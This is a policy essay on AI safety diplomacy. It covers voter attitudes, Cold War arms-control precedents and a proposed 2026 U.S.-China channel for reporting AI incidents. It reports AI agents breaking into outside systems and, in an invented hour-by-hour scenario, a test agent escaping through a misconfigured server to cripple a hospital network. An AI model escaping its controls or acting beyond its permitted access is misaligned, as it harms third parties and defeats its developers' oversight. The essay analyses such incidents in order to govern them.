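People closer to power may be less cautious about AI than the public. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents with high incomes, high levels of education and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others.

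### From opinion to policy

Public support for AI safety has little effect on federal policy, partly because few voters base their vote on it. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Roughly nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two.

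People can care about the dangers of AI and still vote on prices or health care, particularly if no candidate seems able to reduce those dangers. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that there was nothing he could do to control AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but about four in ten trusted neither party on the subject. A politician who ignores AI safety therefore loses few votes to an opponent who promises to make AI safer.

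Voters also disagree about who would best regulate AI. In a Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Policymakers in Washington respond to pressures other than public opinion. Transformer quotes Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, calling it "an open secret" that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

Public opinion alone does not seem to have moved federal policy much. TIME reported in 2024 that a large majority of voters doubted the case for racing China without domestic regulation, but the White House adopted much of that case the following year. In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed an order making government review of powerful models voluntary, the AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The accord on safety controls came only after the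 summer's accidents, though most voters had wanted such controls for at least a year.

Public opinion may be more able to block AI policies than to create them. The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws, which the public also disliked, though senators were hearing from state governments too. Public concern may have more influence now than it did in June, when Jain's poll was taken. By September, 69% of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and data centres had become an issue in several major election races. Voters who object to data centres because of noise may still elect candidates who will regulate AI models.

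## Earlier hotlines and shared safety measures between rivals

The Cold War and the last three decades of U.S.–China relations offer some evidence about whether competing governments keep paying for safety and whether they answer each other in a crisis, which opinion polls can't show.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Around 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, and its control over some of them was weak. A history by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, published by Columbia University, quotes an account of American inspectors finding an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons and ready for take-off, with a German or Turkish pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

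The remedy was the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those with American forces. The order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memo by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner expected the available locks to stop a deranged individual and to deter troops from using the weapons without permission. The locks would not necessarily make a weapon useless to an army that seized it.

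The widest version of the programme would cost about $23 million, roughly 0.05% of a year's American military spending. Wiesner expected no loss of reliability, because if war seemed close, commanders could release the codes to officers in the field and be as ready to fire as before. In March 1963 the programme got the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

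Even so, installation was slow. Bellovin writes that the military long resisted the locks, then accepted them because locked weapons could be spread more widely in a tense period without loss of control. In 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members (presumably Greece and Turkey), the defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no locks. Fitting the locks took two more years. According to a popular story, the secret code was 00000000 for years, but Bellovin (2004) explains in *The secret code is 00000000* that the story confuses these locks with a different kind of control.

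The United States also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks on its nuclear weapons, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech without revealing the designs. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, though it is unclear how much American openness contributed to them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the locks as a precedent for making a rival's AI safer. It suggests that cooperating on incident reporting may be safer than providing technical help.

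The United States paid for the locks at the height of an arms race, which is evidence against the collapse claim. But the locks were an easy case because they cost little, did not slow weapons production, and gave the military something it wanted. A long pause in AI development has none of these advantages.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons and ordered the stockpile destroyed, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, followed in 1972. Britain's draft had included verification and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text, according to lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2019).

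The Soviet Union signed the treaty but expanded its programme. In 1973 it founded Biopreparat, an agency that hid weapons work behind civilian research. At its peak the whole programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons*. Western governments suspected cheating but had little proof until October 1989, when the director of a Biopreparat institute defected. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992.

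Safety inside the programme was poor. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that workers there had raised concerns about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Yeltsin admitted the truth only thirteen years later. Secrecy may explain this neglect better than competition, since no outsider could inspect the laboratory or complain about it.

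According to the slides from the University of Maryland, nobody knows whom the Soviet military meant to attack with its biological weapons, and the genetically modified germs never reached the stockpile. The scientists who proposed the new research in 1971 did so partly to compete for molecular genetics funding. Gan's model of an AI agreement assumes that a government cheats only if it expects to gain, but that may not hold for a programme that grows out of competition for funding.

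In the late 1960s the United States fed Moscow false hints that it had a secret biological weapons programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who call this "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened Soviet suspicions. They can't prove that it did, because none of the available Politburo documents mentions the hints.

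The case is strong evidence against a treaty that nobody can verify, but weaker evidence that restraint by one side is ruinous. The United States gave up these weapons while its rival built more, and suffered no obvious military loss because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up the lead in AI might have no such substitute.

### Why inspections are hard to accept

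Rivals usually don't let inspectors in, even if unverified treaties invite cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that the openness that proves a state is keeping its promise can also expose it to attack. Unlike Gan, Coe and Vaynman treat the resources that monitoring uses as negligible and focus on the secrets it reveals.

In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other rewards it for not doing so. Let λ be the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, τ the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded, and k the cost of the work. Let G be what the cheater gains if it succeeds, compared with what it gets once the deal has collapsed, and let S be the extra value that the deal creates for the two states together. With δ as the weight on the next period, a deal without inspectors can hold only if

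δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the largest reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the value of cheating. Suppose S = 4, G = 10, k = 0.1 and δ = 0.95. If secret work has a 10% chance of success in each period, the rival must have at least a 14% chance of detecting it. If the weapon takes longer to build and the chance of success is 5%, a detection chance of about 5% is enough. A rival whose spies and satellites detect 6% of secret work could therefore make a deal without inspectors over the slower weapon but not the faster one.

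For the fast weapon, the states need inspectors, and a second condition applies. The inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries:

- **Between the world wars**, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Commercial aircraft could become bombers, so a limit needed intrusive inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were.
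- **During the Cold War**, satellites could count missiles in fixed silos but not small missiles on trucks. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept such inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after they found a narrower method, a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.
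- **In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War**, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service although he had no banned weapons left to hide. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took his obstruction as a sign of guilt.

The theory fits these cases well, but officials' stated fears of espionage are imperfect evidence, since a government that doesn't want a deal can use them as an excuse. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can usefully work out how to enforce it.

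The missile treaty is the most encouraging case for AI because a technical invention made inspection safe enough to accept. Methods for checking what chips are doing would have to make inspection similarly safe.

### The Moscow–Washington line

A hotline requires much less openness than an inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive, decode and translate an important letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. They signed the agreement in June 1963 and opened the line on 30 August.

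The Washington–Moscow hotline was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone shown in films. Each side sent written messages in its own language, which gave translators time to work and leaders time to consider their replies. Operators tested the link every hour by sending passages of literature and other harmless text.

Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages in six days. After Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* on 8 June, Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid, so that Moscow would not mistake them for a force joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop. Johnson moved American warships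 closer to Syria.

The two governments used the line again in October 1973, as a ceasefire between Israel and Egypt was breaking down. Moscow sent the most alarming message of that crisis through its ambassador instead. On 24 October he telephoned Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, and read out a letter saying Moscow might have to act alone. Washington raised the alert level of its forces around the world before it replied.

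We can't tell from either crisis whether the line prevented a war, because both governments wanted to avoid one and had other ways to talk. Its clearest success was the *Liberty* message, which explained a military movement that the other side could see and might have misread. The line also carried threats as well as reassurance.

### Rules at sea and routine notices

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals, and not aim guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks. The agreement didn't limit how many ships either country built or where they sailed. The two navies met privately every year to review complaints.

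Serious incidents became rarer, although relations were also improving for other reasons. The agreement could not settle political disputes. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right of passage there.

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, staffed around the clock. The centers sent notices, at first mainly of missile launches and later of weapons movements and inspections under arms treaties. They were not meant for conversations between leaders in a crisis. Under New START, the last treaty limiting U.S. and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023, or nearly six a day.

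Handling messages every day showed staff that the equipment worked and that someone would answer. Regular use also meant that a notice didn't cause the alarm that the first call in years would have. Because the format was fixed, officers could fill in the type of missile, the place and the time without asking a minister to approve the wording, and translators had little to misunderstand. The receiving country could then check the notice against its satellite data, so each accurate notice gave it some evidence that the sender was honest.

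Advance notice helps only if it reaches the right people. Norway notified Russia's foreign ministry before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and aides brought Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike.

Routine exchanges between rivals can end when political relations break down. Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and stopped sending most of the notifications the treaty required, though it promised to keep announcing missile launches. The treaty expired in February 2026.

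### The U.S.–China record

In 1998, the United States and China adopted some of the same measures, agreeing on a hotline between their presidents and signing a maritime consultation agreement. The agreement set up regular meetings about safety at sea but, unlike the American–Soviet one, contained no rules for captains. The two defence ministries added a telephone link in 2008. In 2014, the governments agreed on voluntary rules for encounters between ships, and they extended them to aircraft a year later.

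Before the 2026 memorandum on military communications, Beijing often failed to use these channels when tension was highest:

| Date | Event | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | American aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin takes President Bill Clinton's call about a week later |
| April 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | Officials first meet the American ambassador about twelve hours later, and China holds the crew for 11 days |
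| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the U.S. House, visits Taiwan | Beijing cancels the maritime consultations and other military talks |
| February 2023 | An American fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refuses a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin |

In 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Biden's adviser on Asia, complained that the hotlines had rung for hours in empty rooms. On the defence link, one side must also request each call, and the other can refuse.

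One explanation, offered by Chinese officials, is that crisis lines encourage risky conduct, much as a seat belt might lead a driver to speed. In their view, Washington will keep sending ships and aircraft close to China if it knows that it can always explain an accident. In June 2023 Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, said that the way to avoid incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away.

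The reasoning is coherent, because people do take more risks when they feel protected. But American patrols continued through years when Beijing did not answer, so its silence has not deterred them much. Soviet leaders faced American patrols too, and still signed the 1972 agreement. Their own navy shadowed American fleets around the world, so they gained from rules that protected both sides. China had less to gain from such rules while most encounters took place near its coast, but it may see more value in them as its navy sails farther away.

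Chinese officers may also lack the authority to speak before the Communist Party's leaders have settled on a position. That would explain slow replies in the first hours, as in 2001, but not the months of suspended talks after Pelosi's visit, which look more like a protest. After the balloon episode, China's defence ministry said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

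These explanations call for different remedies. Routine notices would help an officer who lacks authority, because the leadership could approve the format in advance. They would do little if a government were withholding contact to show displeasure. Beijing has sometimes given notice, as in September 2024, when it warned Washington in advance of a long-range missile test over the Pacific while relations were still tense.

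### Private developers, unclear blame and nothing to count

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) draws on work by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison to explain how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Governments built nuclear weapons, but private companies are developing AI. This matters for hotlines, which are of little use if the person answering knows no more than the caller. An officer who reports a missile launch works for the government that launched the missile, while an official who reports an AI accident must first hear about it from a company, which may fear lawsuits or want to protect a product launch. Google, for example, disclosed its models' hacking only after a newspaper asked.

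Blame is also harder to assign for an AI incident than for a collision between warships, where both captains know whose ships were involved. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign bank might belong to a company, a criminal using an open-weight model, or a government pretending to be either.

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres to exchange messages about dangerous activity on computer networks. In October 2016 Washington used this channel to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The channel delivered the warning, but it could not establish who had done what, and Moscow did not admit responsibility.

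Finally, a dangerous AI system is not a visible object that inspectors can count. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring its neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement that would reveal whether an AI system is dangerous. Inspectors can count the chips that frontier training needs, so Fujimoto and Benz overstate the problem when they suggest that AI advances need only small laboratories and computing clusters. But the same chips can run a customer-service chatbot or a cyberattack. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general problem that states want to limit military uses of a technology without losing valuable civilian ones.

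An incident notice avoids part of this difficulty because it describes something that has already happened, so no one has to measure a model's capabilities. It still needs an agreed definition of an incident. A missile launch has an obvious start and a visible trail, but a company may spend weeks working out whether a model escaped its controls or followed a badly written instruction.

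## The proposed AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel, a standing line on which each government could notify and question the other about dangerous events. They first discussed the idea almost three years earlier. In their public accounts of the agreement, each government described the channel in a single sentence, which leaves most of the practical decisions open.

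### From Woodside to Washington

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping held the first high-level U.S.–China talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Xi seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the presidents authorised further talks in Geneva the following May.

The Geneva talks went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". That suspicion is understandable, since Washington was restricting China's access to chips while asking it to limit its own AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in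 the talks, doubts that Beijing was as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its risks as it claimed.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the American statement. The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The agreement covers only that decision and does not keep AI out of the rest of nuclear command and control, though people sometimes describe it that way. A president who ordered a launch because an AI warning system had reported an attack would still comply, because a human made the decision.

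Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but found it uninterested. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May, the two governments quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A senior American official said its form was "yet to be determined". Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. A more hopeful commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the Beijing meeting with giving dialogue on AI a more pragmatic framework.

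On 21 July Reuters reported that the two governments were planning an official dialogue on AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the dialogue because it feared losing its lead. They pointed to the AI partnerships with 28 countries that China had just announced in Shanghai. By contrast, American specialists worry that Beijing will plead weakness to win concessions, as they think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

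Some incidents that summer were also of the kind a channel might cover, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the U.S. government's international broadcaster. That breach crossed a border, but the United States and Australia are allies and could handle it without a special channel.

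From 20 to 23 September, trade negotiators led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York and Washington. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, they also held the dialogue's first session. Xi then met Trump at the White House. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

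### What the two governments wrote

The White House published its account late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council followed on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which match closely. Each describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

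The most visible difference is the name for the technology. In the White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, the two leaders agree to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The State Council kept using "AI". An officer who took the American term literally might think the channel didn't cover an accident with an ordinary AI agent, so the two governments should list the kinds of system they mean.

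The texts leave out nearly everything else an operator would need. Berkowitz (2026) observed at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

American officials have given some of the missing details in speeches and interviews. Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*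 (2026)). He also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

The Chinese foreign ministry has been vaguer. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, an idea with little support in Washington.

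### Shenzhen and the December summit

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, 2026). The same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but didn't mention AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026).

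The next day, Bessent announced what sounded like a larger agreement. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Later in the interview, he said the rule was that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. A general who ordered an attack and then let a swarm of drones choose its own targets would satisfy the second rule but not the first.

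VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains either version. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump said he and Xi had also agreed on "joint guardrails" and wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but gave no details.

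The table separates what the governments have put in writing from what officials have said about it:

| Subject | In writing | Said by officials |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over using nuclear weapons | Both governments, November 2024 | – |
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments, September 2026 | Bessent expects it to cover testing methods |
| Incident channel | Both governments, September 2026 | Bessent wants prompt warnings about each side's own models |
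| Human control over military AI | No | Bessent, November 2026 |
| Joint guardrails | No | Trump, November 2026 |

The 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons is much narrower than the one Bessent described, but it is firmer because each government can hold the other to its published wording.

The channel is still only a promise, and it is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Published accounts of Shenzhen cover the presidents' meeting but don't mention a session, a definition of an incident or an opening date for the channel.

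The presidents may soon have another chance to discuss the channel. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December (aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)), which would be their fourth meeting of the year. The summit's main themes are cutting regulation, energy security and new technologies, according to the Romanian report *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). A useful result would be modest, such as naming two offices and setting a date for a first test message.

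### What would trigger a notice

The specialists who have made proposals disagree most about how serious an incident must be to trigger the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage, whether physical or economic. Chan's example is an AI that launches a cyberattack by accident and forces a hospital to close.

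Under Triolo's trigger, Washington would notify Beijing as soon as it knew an American AI agent was inside a Chinese hospital's network, while under Chan's it could wait until the agent was harming the hospital. The earlier notice is far more useful to the hospital, but a low threshold could produce so many notices that nobody reads them carefully.

If the two governments had to report any unauthorised access by an AI, experience so far suggests that accidents during testing would produce a manageable number of notices. Anthropic's review of its own test runs, for instance, found only three break-ins. Criminals' use of AI would produce far more, so this low threshold makes sense only for agents that a developer is running itself. The governments could also adopt two thresholds, with a routine notice for any unauthorised access and an urgent one for serious harm.

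Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, sorts incidents by cause instead of severity, separating accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel would be most informative about accidents, because a government can say a good deal about an accident at one of its own companies but will rarely report an attack it ordered. After a criminal attack, it may know no more than the victim does.

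### Who answers, and what the notice contains

Triolo thinks the line would need dedicated technical staff, working either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests Chinese models, is an obvious candidate on the American side. Sisson adds that if an incident involved nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, both countries' leaders should be told quickly. The technical staff would therefore need a way to alert those leaders at any hour.

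Trade negotiators currently run the dialogue. This helps in one way, because Bessent and He meet often and both governments want their talks to succeed. But neither a finance ministry nor a vice premier for economic affairs handles break-ins at hospitals, and a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks too. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules on renting advanced chips abroad, and two Chinese ministries objected. The meeting still went ahead, which is mildly encouraging. Once the channel exists, it would be safer if officials with no part in trade bargaining ran it.

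Neither government has published a format for notices. The Soviet–American experience favours a fixed form that leaders approve in advance. For a runaway agent, a first notice could be very short:

- when the incident began and whether it is still going on;
- the internet addresses and accounts the agent is using;
- whether the developer has stopped the agent, and whether copies might still be running;
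- a contact who can answer technical questions at any hour.

These details would help the victim defend itself without revealing how the developer trained the model or what else it can do. A second notice can explain the cause, because investigators may need days to find it and a wrong explanation in the first hour would make later ones harder to believe.

Each government should also be able to use the form to ask about an intrusion it has detected. Bessent speaks of each side warning about its own models, but the victim often notices an intrusion before the developer does. A Chinese official who traces an attack to an American data centre should be able to ask whether it is an accident and get an answer, even if the first answer is that Washington doesn't know yet.

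### How governments would learn of an incident

Triolo thinks that before the two countries can agree on a threshold for telling each other about serious AI incidents, both need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report them, because a government can't report an accident it hasn't heard about.

The United States has no such federal rule. State laws usually allow three days or more to report, though California's deadline is much shorter when lives are in immediate danger. The reports go to state offices, which have no channel to Beijing. China's government can get information from companies more easily when it chooses to, but local officials and managers may still hide bad news from their superiors, as those responsible for the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk did.

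A federal reporting rule would be useful even if the channel never opened, because American officials also need to know quickly when an American company's AI agent attacks an American hospital. The rule would add little work, since the company must investigate anyway and a first report takes perhaps an hour.

### Keeping secrets and testing the line

Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The hardest information to share is probably how an AI agent broke in. If an American agent entered the hospital's network through a previously unknown software flaw, a full explanation would give Chinese intelligence a new way into every network with the same software, including American ones. Washington could first tell the software's maker, wait for a fix, and give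 Beijing only enough information to protect the hospital.

The receiving government also needs to limit who sees a notice. A company that expects its reports to reach foreign competitors or hostile lawyers will say as little as it can. The two governments could agree to use notices only for defence and to keep them confidential for a fixed period, but neither could easily check that the other complied.

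An AI agent capable of taking over a hospital's network might also interfere with ordinary email and telephones, or send a convincing false message in a government's name. The channel should therefore run separately from the public internet and let each side confirm who is writing. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has a project called CATALINK to develop a resilient communications system for international crises.

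In *Before the first AI crisis*, the institute's response to the September summit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The two governments could practise on an AI line with old incidents, whereas Moscow and Washington tested their hotline with harmless text. Each side would write the notice it should have sent after a well-known accident, such as the one at Hugging Face, and the other would say what was missing. This would test the translators and the definitions as well as the equipment, and reveal little that isn't already public.

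Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the two governments should begin with an even simpler conversation about how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University wants working teams on both sides to talk more to put the presidents' general understandings into practice (Global Times). Scholars and retired officials could also draft definitions unofficially. They resumed semi-official exchanges on nuclear weapons in 2024 while official talks were stalled.

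### An accident, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills overnight. The agent escapes through a badly configured server, finds a stolen password online, and uses it to enter the network of a hospital in Nanjing, where it starts using the hospital's computers for its own task. The example is invented, and the timings assume that nearly everyone does their job well:

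| Hour | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the hospital's network | Nobody notices |
| 1 | Monitors flag unusual traffic, and staff stop the test | A program the agent left behind keeps running, and patient records slow down |
| 2 | Engineers search the logs for everything the agent reached | The records system fails, and the hospital diverts ambulances |
| 3 | Engineers identify the hospital, and the company calls the federal government | Officials trace the intrusion to an American data centre and suspect a spy agency |
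| 4 | A duty officer sends the first notice | A duty officer acknowledges it and passes the details to investigators |
| 5 | Engineers list the files the agent changed | The hospital blocks the stolen account and removes the program |
| 8 | A second notice answers investigators' questions | Investigators compare the notices with the hospital's own logs |
| 24 | The company sends a fuller report | The hospital has restored most records from backups |

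The most certain benefit goes to the patients. Without a notice, the hospital's technicians would have to work out on their own which password the agent stole and what it left behind, which could take days. A notice saves that time even if the Chinese government doesn't believe its explanation of the cause.

The larger benefit is avoiding retaliation. At hour 3, Chinese officials know that someone in the United States has crippled a hospital. They might cut off American companies' networks or order a cyberattack in return, and Washington would see an attack with no apparent cause. A notice at hour 4 gives both governments a reason to wait. It is hard to judge how often such a notice would matter, because governments seldom answer a single cyberattack within hours. It would matter most during a crisis, such as one over Taiwan, when each side already expected the other to strike.

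Several things could go wrong. The monitors might miss the escape, or the company might spend a day consulting lawyers before it calls anyone, which no federal rule forbids. Before the duty officer can honestly call the intrusion an accident, someone has to confirm that an American intelligence agency wasn't responsible, and the agency may be slow to answer. The Chinese officer may have to wait to acknowledge the message until senior officials have decided what it means, as may have happened after the Hainan collision in 2001. A ministry in Beijing may also receive the warning but not pass it on to Nanjing, as happened in Moscow with Norway's rocket notice.

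If the agent came from a Chinese laboratory and the hospital were in Ohio, the steps would be the same. They would be very different if criminals had downloaded an open-weight model and deployed it themselves. The developer would have no logs and no way to stop the agent, so its government could offer little beyond a denial and perhaps technical advice about the model. Since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, Washington may get this reply to many of its questions.

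### Can a notice be believed?

An obvious objection is that a government could attack deliberately and then report an accident. A calculation shows how much damage this possibility does. Suppose Chinese investigators initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 40%. They believe Washington would send an accident notice after 95% of real accidents, but also after 50% of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. Once a notice arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate is

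(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.95), or about 26%.

A notice has some value even if it is often a lie. It becomes much more valuable if it includes details that investigators can check and an attacker would hate to reveal, such as every account the agent had taken over. If Washington would provide those details after only 10% of deliberate attacks, the chance falls to about 7%.

The less obvious danger is that Beijing could misread the lack of a notice. With the first set of numbers, if no notice arrives, Beijing's estimate of the chance that the incident was deliberate rises from 40% to 87%, because it expects to hear about nearly every accident. But the company may not have noticed the accident yet. If Washington reports only half of accidents in time, silence is equally likely after an accident and an attack, and the estimate should stay at 40%. A channel could therefore make a misunderstanding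 worse if it opens before companies can reliably detect their own accidents, or if each side overestimates how much the other knows. These risks are a strong reason to build domestic reporting first and to let either side ask questions.

### Weakness and silence

A notice can also expose weakness by revealing to a rival that one of the reporting country's leading companies lost control of a model, and perhaps that the model can break into a well-defended network. This is less of a concern when the victim is in the other country, since the victim already knows about the break-in and will probably learn its source. It is a much greater concern for accidents that stay inside a company. Governments are unlikely to volunteer those to a rival, and they would probably not use a channel that required them to.

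The most serious objection is that Beijing may not answer, given its record with earlier hotlines. It would have more reason to answer on an AI channel. A message about a hospital requires nothing of China and gives it useful information, whereas American calls about patrols and balloons usually concerned actions that Beijing resented. Routine messages would also make it harder for Beijing to refuse contact in protest, because it would lose warnings that protect Chinese networks. But a government angry enough might accept that loss, and nothing in the September agreement prevents it from refusing.

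Some American specialists also worry that any talks give Beijing an opportunity to extract concessions. Remler wants Washington to approach AI diplomacy with "clear-eyed expectations" tied to its own interests. An incident channel carries little of this risk because it limits neither country's chips nor its models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

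### What a channel changes for safety investment

The channel's best chance of raising safety investment is through the domestic reporting rules it would require. If companies had to tell the government about every serious escape, accidents would be harder to hide. Lawsuits, lost customers and official scrutiny would then make the company that caused an accident bear a small part of society's losses, which makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Either country could adopt such a rule alone, but a promise to notify the other would give it another reason to do so.

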